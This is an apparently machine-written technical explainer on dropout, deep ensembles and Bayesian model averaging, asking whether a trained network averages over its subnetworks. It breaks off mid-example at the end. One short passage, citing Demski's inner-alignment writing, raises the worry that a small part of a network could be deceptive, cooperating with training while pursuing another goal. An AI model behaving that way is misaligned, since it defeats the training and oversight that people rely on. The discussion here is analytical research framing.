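# Dropout, deep ensembles and lottery tickets: does one neural network average over many sub-models, and could they differ in their goals?

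## What would it mean for one network to average over many sub-models?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It might, for example, take in a photograph and return a probability for each label in a list. Engineers train the network by running it on many examples and adjusting these numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs.

Several findings about training have led people to describe a single network as many models in one. Dropout, a training method from 2012, randomly switches off some of a network's parts at each step, so each step trains a different, smaller network. Researchers often compare it with deep ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Lottery tickets are small networks inside larger ones that train well on their own. One could easily conclude from these findings that a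 trained network averages over the smaller models it contains, much as Bayesian statistics averages over rival hypotheses. Whether this is true depends on what "average" and "model" mean.

### Networks, masks and subnetworks

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable weight for that connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

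The training loss measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. For classification, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. Training computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way.

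A mask is a list with a one or a zero for each unit in a network. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the vector that determines which units a model includes. The network multiplies each unit's output by its entry in the list, so the units with a zero drop out of the computation and the rest form a subnetwork. A mask can also act on single weights instead of whole units. Either way, the number of subnetworks grows very fast. A network with 20 maskable units has 2²⁰ of them, a little over a million, and one with 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹. Subnetworks that keep the same connection share its weight, so a training step that changes the weight changes all of them.

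### Two ways to average two models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models into one. In bagging, an older method that Warde-Farley and colleagues compare dropout to, each model trains on a different subset of the same data and the ensemble averages their predictions.

Two common ways to average predictions are the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean. Suppose model A gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and 10% of showing a dog, while model B gives 20% and 80%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 55% cat and 45% dog. The geometric mean multiplies the two probabilities for each label and takes the square root, which gives √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.424 for cat and √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.283 for dog. These don't add up to one, so we divide both by their total, 0.707, to get 60% cat and 40% dog. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating and renormalising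 gives the same result. So does averaging the scores that go into the softmax and then applying it, which makes the geometric mean convenient for neural networks.

The two means can disagree a lot when one model is very sure. If model B's probability for cat drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean still gives cat 45%, but the geometric mean falls to about 9%. Only the geometric mean lets a single confident model nearly rule out an answer.

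On any example, neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean can have a higher loss than the average loss of its members. For the arithmetic mean, this follows from the convexity of the negative logarithm, and for the geometric mean, from the fact that the total in the last step never exceeds one. If the photograph in the first example does show a cat, A's loss is 0.11 and B's is 1.61, for an average of 0.86, while the arithmetic mean has a loss of 0.60 and the geometric mean 0.51. Either mean can still do worse than the best member, as both do here compared with A.

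How much an ensemble gains depends on how different its members' mistakes are. If k models each predict a number, and their errors have mean zero, variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their average prediction has variance σ²/k + (1 − 1/k)ρσ². Averaging ten models with independent errors therefore cuts the variance to a tenth of σ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to 55% of σ², and averaging ten copies of one model doesn't reduce it.

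### Bayesian model averaging

Both examples gave every model equal weight. Bayesian model averaging weights each model based on the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, present it as a remedy for data analysts' habit of picking one model and proceeding as if it had generated the data, which makes their conclusions overconfident.

Start with models M₁ to M_K and give each a prior probability p(Mₖ), the probability before anyone sees the data. Then Bayes' rule gives each model's posterior probability after data D:

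p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The term p(D | Mₖ) is the probability that model k gave to the data that in fact turned up. The prediction for a new outcome y uses all the models at once:

p(y | D) = Σₖ p(y | Mₖ, D) p(Mₖ | D)

Yao (2019) gives both formulas in *Bayesian Aggregation* and warns that a vague prior on a model's own unknown parameters lowers the model's posterior probability, because p(D | Mₖ) averages over that prior. In Yao's example, widening the prior on one parameter from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 divides the model's posterior weight by roughly ten, even though both priors are practically flat over the range of the data.

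For a neural network, the usual hypotheses are settings of the weights, and since there are infinitely many of them, the sum becomes an integral. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes a common approach, which is to draw several weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their predictions equally. Some researchers treat dropout's random masks as such draws, but the paper disputes this. The equal average is still Bayesian if the draws come from the true posterior, because a region of settings with twice the posterior probability turns up twice as often. But each draw is a whole network, so averaging over draws doesn't imply that any one network contains an average.

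### How the weights pile up

A coin example can show how posterior weights change. One model gives heads a probability of 80%, another gives it 40%, and each has a prior probability of one half. The coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, which matches neither model's prediction but is exactly their equally weighted average.

Every ten flips with six heads and four tails multiply the odds in favour of the 40% model by (0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴) / (0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴) = 81/64, or about 1.27. That's a weak push, but it compounds:

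| Flips so far (60% heads) | Weight on the 80% model | Weight on the 40% model | Bayesian prediction for heads | Equal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 55.9% | 57.7% | 60% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 91.3% | 43.5% | 60% |
| 200 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 40.4% | 60% |

The Bayesian prediction starts out correct and gets worse as evidence comes in. The ordinary ensemble keeps its fixed weights and stays correct.

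The arithmetic is correct, but Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the models on the list generated all of the data. When that is true, it does very well. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, ten flips with eight heads would put 96.6% of the weight on the right model, and Bayesian averaging would predict heads with a probability of about 79%, while the equal vote would stay at 60%. The machine learning researcher Thomas Minka made this point about the assumption in a two-page note, *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002), in response to a comparison where Bayesian averaging came last among several methods of combining models. He described Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection", because the weights stay spread out only while there are too few data to tell the hypotheses apart.

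Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each hypothesis takes one circle as the boundary. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging instead shifts its weight to the topmost circle, which fits slightly better because the circles aren't placed quite symmetrically. As the training set grows, the average becomes less accurate on new points. Minka adds that even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, all the weight ends up on the second hypothesis.

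Yao states that, with enough data, Bayesian averaging gives weight 1 to the model closest to the truth, even if other models are almost as close. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with the model instead of the truth. In the coin example, the extra loss per flip is 0.081 for the 40% model and 0.105 for the 80% model, so with enough flips the 40% model gets all the weight.

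Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, traces the effect to the position of a logarithm. The Bayesian weights w are the ones that minimise

Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ / priorₖ) − Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ log pₖ(yᵢ)

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i. The first term is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and it stays bounded. The second grows with every observation, and it is an average of the models' separate scores. An average of separate scores is best when all the weight sits on the best scorer. In the coin example the 40% model scores −0.754 per flip and the 80% model −0.778, and any split between them lands in between. Vassend's change is to take the logarithm of the combined prediction instead, so that the second term becomes −Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ). Now the equal vote scores −0.673, better than either model alone, and the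 weights have a reason to stay spread out.

So data can set the weights of an ensemble without making it a Bayesian average over its members. Stacking, which Yao compares with Bayesian averaging, chooses the weights that make the combination best at predicting data the models haven't seen. The two methods also treat duplicates differently. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) gives an example with eight bell-curve models, where a second copy of the fourth is added to the list. If the copy gets its own equal prior, Bayesian averaging doubles the weight on that curve, while stacking's predictions in theory don't change. Duplicates matter for neural networks because a large network has a huge number of subnetworks that differ by a single unit, and a method that counts each as a separate hypothesis gives more weight to the kinds of subnetwork that have the most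 near-copies.

A Bayesian can keep a mixture by treating the combinations themselves as the hypotheses, as Minka suggests. In the coin example, each hypothesis would be a different split between the two models, and the posterior would concentrate on the even split.

### A test for a single network

For a network to average over sub-models in the literal sense, three things have to be true of it.

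1. The network contains parts that each give a complete answer. A part takes the input and returns a full prediction that is a reasonable attempt at the task, as a model in an ensemble does.
2. Each part carries a voting weight, which is a different thing from the connection weights inside the network. In an ordinary ensemble the voting weights can be fixed and equal. In the Bayesian version the data must set them, in proportion to the prior times the probability that the part gave to the data.
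3. The network's output is the weighted combination of those answers, by the arithmetic or the geometric mean.

Each condition can be tested. One can run a part alone and measure its loss, check whether its influence grows with its success on the data, and compute the combination explicitly and compare it with the whole network's output. Bagging counts as averaging over models, though its equal weights aren't Bayesian, because it explicitly averages the predictions of complete models.

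The first condition, that each sub-model can do the task alone, matters most, because without it the third is almost trivial to meet. The scores in the last layer of a classifier are sums of contributions from the units below. If there are 1,000 such units, one can multiply each unit's contribution by 1,000, pass it through the softmax, and call the result a model. The geometric mean of these 1,000 "models", rescaled to sum to 1, is exactly the network's output. This is true of any network with a softmax at the end, so it doesn't show how the network works. A unit that responds to, say, a curved edge can't tell a cat from a dog by itself, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

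### What "goal" means here

Sub-models that give different answers don't necessarily have different goals. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and its goal is whatever it steers towards. Abram Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, uses a broad definition that includes any strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, even one as simple as a thermostat's, whether or not the system plans or searches through options. He also considers a narrower definition, on which the system must represent its objective separately from its knowledge of the world. The broader definition is easier to apply because it only requires observing behaviour. Even under that definition, a network that only labels photographs has no goal, because it isn't steering towards anything. Two sub-models inside it could disagree about every picture without either having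 a goal.

Two policies can behave the same on all inputs like their training data and still have different goals. Suppose a robot learns to return to its charger in a building where the charger always stands beside the lift. A policy that heads for the charger and a policy that heads for the lift behave the same in every training run, and the difference shows only when the charger is moved. Inputs like the training data are called in-domain, and inputs that differ from it in a relevant way, such as a building with the charger away from the lift, are called out-of-domain.

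People who worry about AI safety ask whether a network is a weighted mixture of sub-models because a small part of such a mixture might be deceptive, cooperating with training while steering towards something else. Demski's "ensemble learning hypothesis" is one version of the mixture idea. A commenter on Demski's post mentioned a "tiny part of deception in the model" and added "not sure exactly what this means".

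## Does a network trained with dropout average its subnetworks?

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed dropout as a remedy for overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does much worse on new ones. They also described it as "a very efficient way of performing model averaging". That description is literally true only if dropout meets the three conditions above: subnetworks that give complete answers, a voting weight for each answer, and an output that combines the weighted answers.

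### The training procedure

Dropout acts mainly on hidden units, which are the units between the input and the last layer. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a training example and draw a new random mask that keeps each hidden unit with probability one half. The mask can also remove some of the inputs, typically 20% of them.
2. Run the example through the subnetwork that remains and compute the loss.
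3. Compute which change in each weight would lower that loss. Weights attached to a missing unit get no change from this example.
4. Average the changes over a small batch of examples, each with its own mask, and move the weights one small step.
5. Put all the units back and start again with new masks.

After training, the full network runs with no mask, so twice as many hidden units are active as in a typical training step. To compensate, a procedure called weight scaling halves their outgoing weights. An equivalent version doubles the outputs of the surviving units during training and leaves the weights unchanged afterwards.

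Dropout produced large gains in 2012. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout on the hidden units cut this to about 130, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well cut it to about 110. On a task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, dropout in one layer lowered the error rate of a single network from 48.6% to 42.4%. But Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) reported in *Dropout* that a network takes two to three times longer to train this way.

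### For the last layer, the average is exact

Suppose N units feed the last layer of a classifier. Unit i outputs hᵢ, its weight for label y is wᵢᵧ, and bᵧ is a constant added to that label's score. If mᵢ is the entry for unit i in a mask m, the subnetwork gives label y the score

sᵧ(m) = Σᵢ mᵢ hᵢ wᵢᵧ + bᵧ

The softmax then gives p(y | m) = exp(sᵧ(m)) / Z(m), where Z(m) is the sum that normalises the probabilities.

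When each unit stays with probability one half, all 2ᴺ masks are equally likely. To get the geometric mean of their predictions, average the logarithms:

average of log p(y | m) = average of sᵧ(m) − average of log Z(m)

The last term is the same for every label, so it disappears on renormalising. In the other term, each mᵢ equals 1 in exactly half of the masks, so

average of sᵧ(m) = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ wᵢᵧ + bᵧ

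That is the score of the full layer with its weights halved. A single run with halved weights therefore gives exactly the renormalised geometric mean of all 2ᴺ subnetworks' predictions. If each unit is kept with probability q instead of ½, the same argument works with each mask weighted by its probability of being drawn, and the weights are multiplied by q.

For example, suppose one unit adds 2 to the score for "cat", another adds 1, and "dog" always scores 0. The four masks give "cat" scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Halving the weights gives a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, which is the normalized geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is 77%.

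Like the earlier example with 1,000 units, this identity holds for any softmax layer, trained or not, so it isn't evidence that the subnetworks perform well. It also requires hᵢ to be the same under every mask, which is true only when dropout is limited to the units that feed the last layer.

### Further back, it can fail

Take one hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), set both inputs to 1, and keep each input with probability one half:

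| Inputs that survive | Sum inside the unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 0 |
| only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| only x₂ | −1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The four subnetworks output 0.25 on average, but weight scaling gives max(0, ½ − ½) = 0. If this output were the score in a two-label classifier, the true geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions would be a probability of 56%, and weight scaling would give 50%.

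The error comes from the bend in the function at zero. If the sum inside the unit were positive under every mask, the unit would output it unchanged, and averaging before or after the unit would give the same number. Weight scaling gives the wrong average when the sum is positive under some masks and negative under others.

*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017) gives a case where the damage is worse. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and weights that all equal 1. On the input (1, −1), the full network outputs 0. With the version of dropout that doubles surviving units, 13 of its 16 subnetworks also output 0, two output 4 and one outputs 8, for an average of 1. If the correct answer is 8, the full network has a squared error of 64, while its subnetworks have an average squared error of 54. The average of the subnetworks' outputs can't have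 a larger squared error than the subnetworks have on average (here its error would be 49), so in this case the full network isn't the average of its subnetworks.

### How large the gap is in trained networks

These are hand-built examples, and trained networks might rarely get into such states. Warde-Farley and colleagues checked this with networks small enough, at two hidden layers of 10 units each, to run every test example through all 2²⁰ masks. They used seven two-label tasks: four pairs of MNIST digits (such as 1 against 7), two pairs of forest types, and an artificial task of deciding whether a point lies inside a diamond. For each task they trained 50 networks with dropout under different random training settings.

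They found no significant difference in error rate between weight scaling and the exact geometric mean on any of the seven tasks. They also compared the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean, which ensembles use more often. The test errors of the two means never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points, and the relative difference rarely exceeded 20%, except on the artificial task.

This is good evidence that weight scaling picks nearly the same labels as the real average, at least in small networks. It's weaker evidence about the probabilities, because the error rate doesn't change when the probability of the predicted label drops from 95% to 85%. The researchers also used the weight-scaled error to decide when to stop training, which may have slightly biased the comparison towards weight scaling.

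Srivastava and colleagues ran a rougher test on a full-sized MNIST problem. They drew random masks at test time and averaged the predictions, a procedure now known as MC dropout. Averaging about 50 random subnetworks matched the error rate of weight scaling. Larger samples did slightly better, but by less than one standard deviation.

### What the subnetworks are like

So the full network approximately averages its subnetworks. Are those subnetworks complete models, like the members of an ordinary ensemble?

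Almost none of the subnetworks ever gets a training step of its own. Hinton and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 3,000 passes over 60,000 images, so they sampled at most 180 million subnetworks. Their smallest network, with 1,600 hidden units, has more than 10⁴⁸¹. Bagging trains each member to completion, but a typical dropout subnetwork works only because other subnetworks' training steps changed the weights it shares with them.

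The training loss is evidence that a typical subnetwork gives a reasonable complete answer. There are so many possible masks that nearly every mask drawn is new, and each training step measures the loss of the drawn subnetwork before that subnetwork has had any training of its own. If the loss keeps falling, then subnetworks that have never been trained themselves are getting better at the task. This evidence covers only typical subnetworks, because random masks keep close to half of the units. The 2ᴺ subnetworks also include tiny ones, and even an empty one, but training almost never draws them.

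Each subnetwork's voting weight is the probability of drawing its mask. The engineer fixes this before training, and the data never change it. If each unit is dropped with probability one half, every subnetwork gets an equal vote. Srivastava and colleagues call weighting models by how well they fit the data, as Bayesian neural networks do, "the more correct approach". To measure what dropout loses, they compared the two methods on a genetics task with only 2,932 training examples, scored in bits, where higher is better. An ordinary network scored 440, dropout 567, and a Bayesian neural network from earlier work 623.

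### Whether averaging is why dropout works

A procedure can produce an average without the average being the source of the benefit. Warde-Farley and colleagues ran two experiments on this.

In the first, they built the ensemble that dropout supposedly imitates. They trained 360 separate networks on MNIST digit classification, each with its own fixed random mask and its own random resample of the training data. The networks had the same kind of shape as dropout's subnetworks but shared no weights. The geometric mean of all 360 networks' predictions had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for the best single network trained with dropout.

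The separate networks' 1.66% error is about what Srivastava and colleagues report for networks without dropout (1.60% for a standard network from earlier work, and 1.62% for one of their own with an ordinary penalty on large weights). If dropout's whole benefit came from combining differently shaped subnetworks, the separate networks should have come closer to its performance. Warde-Farley and colleagues note that their ensemble of 360 is tiny next to dropout's, and that they chose training settings that worked well with dropout, which may have suited the separate networks badly. Still, the result suggests that sharing weights accounts for much of dropout's benefit.

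The second experiment, "dropout boosting", keeps dropout's random masks but corrects each subnetwork according to the whole ensemble's prediction, whereas ordinary dropout uses the subnetwork's own prediction. Suppose the ensemble gives the right label a probability of 99% while the current subnetwork gives it 40%. Dropout makes a large correction, in proportion to the missing 60%, while boosting makes a very small one, in proportion to the missing 1%, because the ensemble is already right.

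The researchers trained 50 networks with dropout, 50 with dropout boosting and 50 with plain training, which uses no masks. Dropout consistently beat plain training. Dropout boosting was no better than plain training on average, and the difference was not significant (p > 0.7). Since dropout and dropout boosting used identical noise, the researchers concluded that noise alone doesn't explain dropout's benefit.

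A little algebra narrows this down further. Renormalising the geometric mean divides it by its total, and for any example,

average loss of the members = loss of their geometric mean + (−log of that total)

In the earlier cat example, the members' average loss was 0.86 and the geometric mean's loss was 0.51. The difference, 0.35, is −log 0.707. It is zero when all members agree, grows as they disagree more, and doesn't depend on which label is right.

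Dropout minimises the left-hand side, while dropout boosting tries to minimise only the first term on the right. The two objectives differ by exactly the disagreement term, and removing that term removed the benefit. This suggests that dropout helps by pushing subnetworks to agree, but it isn't conclusive, because dropout boosting uses a biased estimate of its objective and the comparison covers one dataset. If it is right, it is a problem for the ensemble reading, because an ordinary ensemble gains from members that make different mistakes, while dropout's training penalises subnetworks for differing.

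### Dropout as a penalty on weights

In simple models the disagreement term turns into a penalty that one can write down without mentioning subnetworks. Take a model that predicts a number y as a weighted sum of inputs xᵢ, with each input kept with probability q. Averaged over all masks, the squared error is

(y − q Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)² + q(1 − q) Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The first part is the error of the weight-scaled model. The second is the variance from the random masks, which penalises large weights, especially where the inputs are large. *Dropout* (2014) derives this result, and *Continuous Dropout* (2019) describes the same factors for a single linear unit: squared weights, squared inputs and the variance of the mask. Minimising the formula directly gives the same result as dropout training without drawing any masks.

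Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this to a wider family of models with no hidden layers. (A regulariser is anything added to training to prevent overfitting.) For logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels, the penalty is approximately

½ · (1 − q)/q · Σₙ Σⱼ pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙⱼ² βⱼ²

where n runs over the training examples, j over the input features, βⱼ is the weight on feature j, and pₙ is the predicted probability for example n. A feature that is usually absent has xₙⱼ = 0 in most examples and costs nothing there. If the model is confident whenever the feature does appear, pₙ(1 − pₙ) is small too. So dropout tolerates a large weight on a rare but informative feature, which an ordinary penalty on squared weights would shrink.

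They tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. On test examples that contained useful features, the model trained with dropout was right 73% of the time and the model trained with the ordinary penalty 66%. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%.

Pierre Baldi and Peter Sadowski connected the two readings, also in 2013. According to *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014), they treated the loss that dropout minimises as an average of the sub-models' losses. For models with no hidden layers, then, "averaging over subnetworks" and "penalising weights" describe the same training objective.

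Dropout is harder to interpret as a penalty in deep networks. If the penalty is the dropout loss minus the full network's loss, it can be negative, as in Helmbold and Long's example, where it is 54 − 64 = −10. They also show that in deep networks the penalty depends on the labels, which it never does in the models of Wager and colleagues. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) calls recent work that writes dropout as a regulariser on the original loss "ill-founded". Much of this trouble comes from using the full network as the baseline. The disagreement term above uses the true geometric mean instead, and for a network with a softmax output it is never negative and never depends on the label, at any depth.

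### Dropout as pressure to work in many contexts

A third account, named in the title of the 2012 paper, is that dropout prevents "co-adaptation". Hinton and colleagues argued that in ordinary training a unit can come to depend on several specific other units, and that such combinations fit the training data but fail on new data. Because dropout can remove any unit, each one has to be useful alongside a random selection of the others. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to all play their parts.

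They also trained two networks to reconstruct digit images, one with dropout and one without. The two reconstructed about equally well, but single units in the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while most units in the other didn't detect anything recognisable. This judgement comes from looking at pictures of the features, so it's suggestive at best.

Helmbold and Long also show that dropout can create co-adaptation as well as break it up. Suppose a network must output 1 when all its inputs are 1, and 0 when they are all 0. It could add up the inputs, but under dropout the sum varies with the number of inputs kept. A better solution uses a block of hidden units in which unit i becomes active only if input i is kept and all the inputs before it are dropped. When the inputs are all 1, exactly one unit in the block is active as long as at least one input is kept. This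 solution needs negative weights, and its units depend heavily on one another's behaviour. Helmbold and Long prove that with more than 18 inputs and enough hidden units, every weight setting that minimises the dropout loss has at least one negative weight.

Weight scaling fails on this construction. When all inputs are 1 and weight scaling halves them, the first unit in the block outputs ½ and the rest output 0. The full network would therefore give ½, while nearly every subnetwork gives 1. Dropout training doesn't guarantee that the final network behaves like the average of its subnetworks, even if the small networks of Warde-Farley and colleagues did.

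Nobody has settled how much each account explains. Warde-Farley and colleagues left open the relative importance of the huge ensemble and of units that work in many contexts. Six years later, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) found that neither the ensemble interpretation nor the Bayesian one dominated research. The evidence does support the narrower claim that a network trained with dropout usually predicts much as an equal vote of its subnetworks would, though the vote is probably not the main reason it predicts well.

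### Current language models

All of this applies only to networks trained with dropout, and most large language models aren't. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) state in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that developers don't use dropout for large language models. Earlier language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 did use it, but dropped only 10% of units. The paper on LLaMA, Meta's later open model, doesn't report using dropout.

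Dropout reduces overfitting, which is less of a problem in pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) because the network now typically passes over an enormous text collection only once. A network that rarely sees the same passage twice has little chance to memorise it. Srivastava and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2014 when they varied the number of MNIST training images. The gain from dropout rose with more data up to a point and then declined.

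Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next word. They compared dropout at various rates with no dropout, and also tried dropout for only the first 35% of training. The models without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. They were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and at answering questions after further training, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the largest model, a dropout rate of 15% did less harm than 30%.

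They also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on models pretrained without dropout, and another worked equally well on both kinds. They guess that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to change together. If that's right, models pretrained without dropout lack some of the redundancy that would let random subnetworks work alone.

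This evidence is limited because the experiments stop at 1.4 billion parameters, far below the largest models, and a developer who doesn't mention dropout may still have used it. Dropout is also still used in fine-tuning, the shorter phase that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Liu and colleagues used it there at rates of 10% and 15% because they went through the fine-tuning data two or three times. But at a rate of 10%, two random subnetworks share about 81% of all the units, compared with 25% at the original rate of 50%, so they are much less like separate models.

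The averaging interpretation has very little support for a model pretrained without dropout. Training uses only the mask that keeps every unit, so the "ensemble" has one member. The softmax identity still holds for the last layer, but it would also hold with random weights. One could remove half of the units at random and run the remaining network, but no step of pretraining would have trained that network to predict well.

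## Is dropout approximate Bayesian inference?

In a Bayesian average, the weight on each hypothesis depends on the data, but dropout weights each subnetwork by a probability that the engineer fixed before training. Even so, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training a network with dropout already performs approximate Bayesian inference. If they are right, the subnetworks are samples from an approximate posterior, and the spread of their predictions for an input measures how uncertain the network's prediction should be.

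### From a prior to the dropout loss

The paper argues through deep Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, built up in layers. A companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), is easier to follow because it makes the argument directly for networks with random weights.

1. Put a prior on the weights. Before any data arrive, each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero, and every setting W of all the weights is one hypothesis.
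2. Apply Bayes' rule. The posterior p(W | D) is proportional to p(D | W) p(W), but nobody can normalise it for a network of useful size.
3. Pick a simpler family of distributions to stand in for the posterior. Take a set of learned weights M and a random mask that keeps each unit with probability q. To draw W, start from M and set to zero all the weights that lead out of a dropped unit. Call the resulting distribution r(W).
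4. Adjust M until r(W) is as close to the posterior as this family allows. Statisticians call this strategy variational inference.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Minimising the divergence from r(W) to the posterior is the same as minimising

−Σₙ E[log p(yₙ | xₙ, W)] + KL(r(W) ‖ p(W))

where n runs over the training examples and E is the average over draws of W. The first term is the usual training loss averaged over masks. If one estimates it with a single random mask per example, the result is a dropout training step. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. With a bell-curve prior it is approximately a constant times the sum of the squared learned weights. This is the ordinary penalty on large weights, also called weight decay. So dropout with weight decay minimises the same objective as the variational method.

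The match also ties the strength of the weight decay, λ, to the prior. For a classifier with N training examples,

λ = q l² / (2N)

where 1/l is the standard deviation of the prior on each weight. With q = ½, a standard deviation of 1 and 50,000 examples, λ is 0.000005. An engineer who keeps λ the same while the dataset grows is therefore changing the prior.

### A divergence that doesn't exist

Taken literally, step 4 fails. For any given M, r(W) puts all its probability on a finite set of points, one for each mask. The prior and the posterior are smooth, so they assign zero probability to any finite set of points, and the KL divergence between r(W) and either of them is undefined.

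Gal and Ghahramani knew this and blurred each point with a little random noise. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the divergence grows without limit as the blur shrinks, but the part that grows doesn't depend on the learned weights, so one can subtract it. They call what remains the quasi-KL divergence. In his thesis, Gal had instead proposed rounding both distributions to an ever finer grid, which leads to the same limit.

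This justifies the training procedure, because the quasi-KL objective has the same gradients as the one Gal and Ghahramani use. But the quasi-KL objective is no longer a bound on the probability the model gives to the data. In ordinary variational inference, that bound lets people compare priors without a separate validation set. Hron and colleagues suggest that losing it may explain why people who use dropout this way usually have to tune the prior by trial and error on held-out data.

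### Reading uncertainty from random passes

The argument gives MC dropout a Bayesian interpretation. MC dropout leaves dropout on after training and averages the outputs of T passes, each with a new random mask. For a classifier, this average is the arithmetic mean of the subnetworks' probabilities. When the network predicts a number, the uncertainty is the variance of the T outputs plus a constant for noise in the data. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

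The spread between passes is supposed to measure uncertainty about the model, which is different from randomness in the world. After a million flips of a fair coin, the next flip is still unpredictable, but we know the probability of heads almost exactly. If the spread measures model uncertainty, it should be large where data are scarce and shrink as more data arrive.

In an early demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and had them predict levels far beyond the last measurement. An ordinary dropout network confidently predicted an absurd value. MC dropout also gave an absurd prediction, but with a wide spread. The spread kept growing with distance from the data when the units computed max(0, x), but stayed bounded when they used a function that levels off.

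They also trained a digit classifier and gradually rotated an image of a 1. Over twelve images, the predicted label went from 1 to 5 to 7. For some of the middle images, the probability of the winning label varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between passes. A single pass could have given a 5 with high confidence, but an operator who saw the spread would know to have a person look at the image.

### The approximate posterior is a set of points

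Le Folgoc and colleagues tested MC dropout on a problem where the exact posterior is known. They built a curve as a weighted sum of ten fixed functions, drew the ten true weights at random, and generated noisy observations from the curve. They applied dropout to the individual weights. With ten weights there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, so the approximate posterior consists of 1,024 points, none of which was the true setting of the weights.

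If a network's two learned weights are (3, 2), dropout's approximate posterior contains the points (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Different data would change the learned weights and so move the first three points, but (0, 0), which ignores the input, would keep the same probability.

The approximation therefore has many peaks even when the true posterior has only one, as it does in the ten-weight problem. Le Folgoc and colleagues call these peaks a design artefact, because they come from the masks and would be there for any dataset, though some users had taken them as a sign that MC dropout captures complicated posteriors. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout approximation is infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for the bell-curve approximations the team tried.

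The objection that dropout gives the true model a probability of zero is weaker than it sounds. A bell curve also gives any single point a probability of zero, although it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that point. Users also care about a network's predictions rather than its exact weights. Dropout in a network with 1,000 maskable units allows about 10³⁰¹ sets of weights, and their predictions might resemble those of the true posterior even if the weights themselves don't. So the better test is whether the spread of predictions behaves as a Bayesian's would.

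### More data need not shrink the spread

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 note that it doesn't. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, correct an error in the note's derivation and keep its conclusion. Their simplest example is a network that estimates the mean of some numbers. It has d units, each unit adds the same learned amount to the output, and dropout keeps each unit with probability q. The ratio of the spread to the estimate is then

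√((1 − q) / (dq))

The number of observations doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does the strength of the weight decay. Suppose there are 100 units, q is ½, there is no weight decay, and the observations average 10. For comparison, suppose a Bayesian starts with a very broad prior and knows that the observations have a standard deviation of 3:

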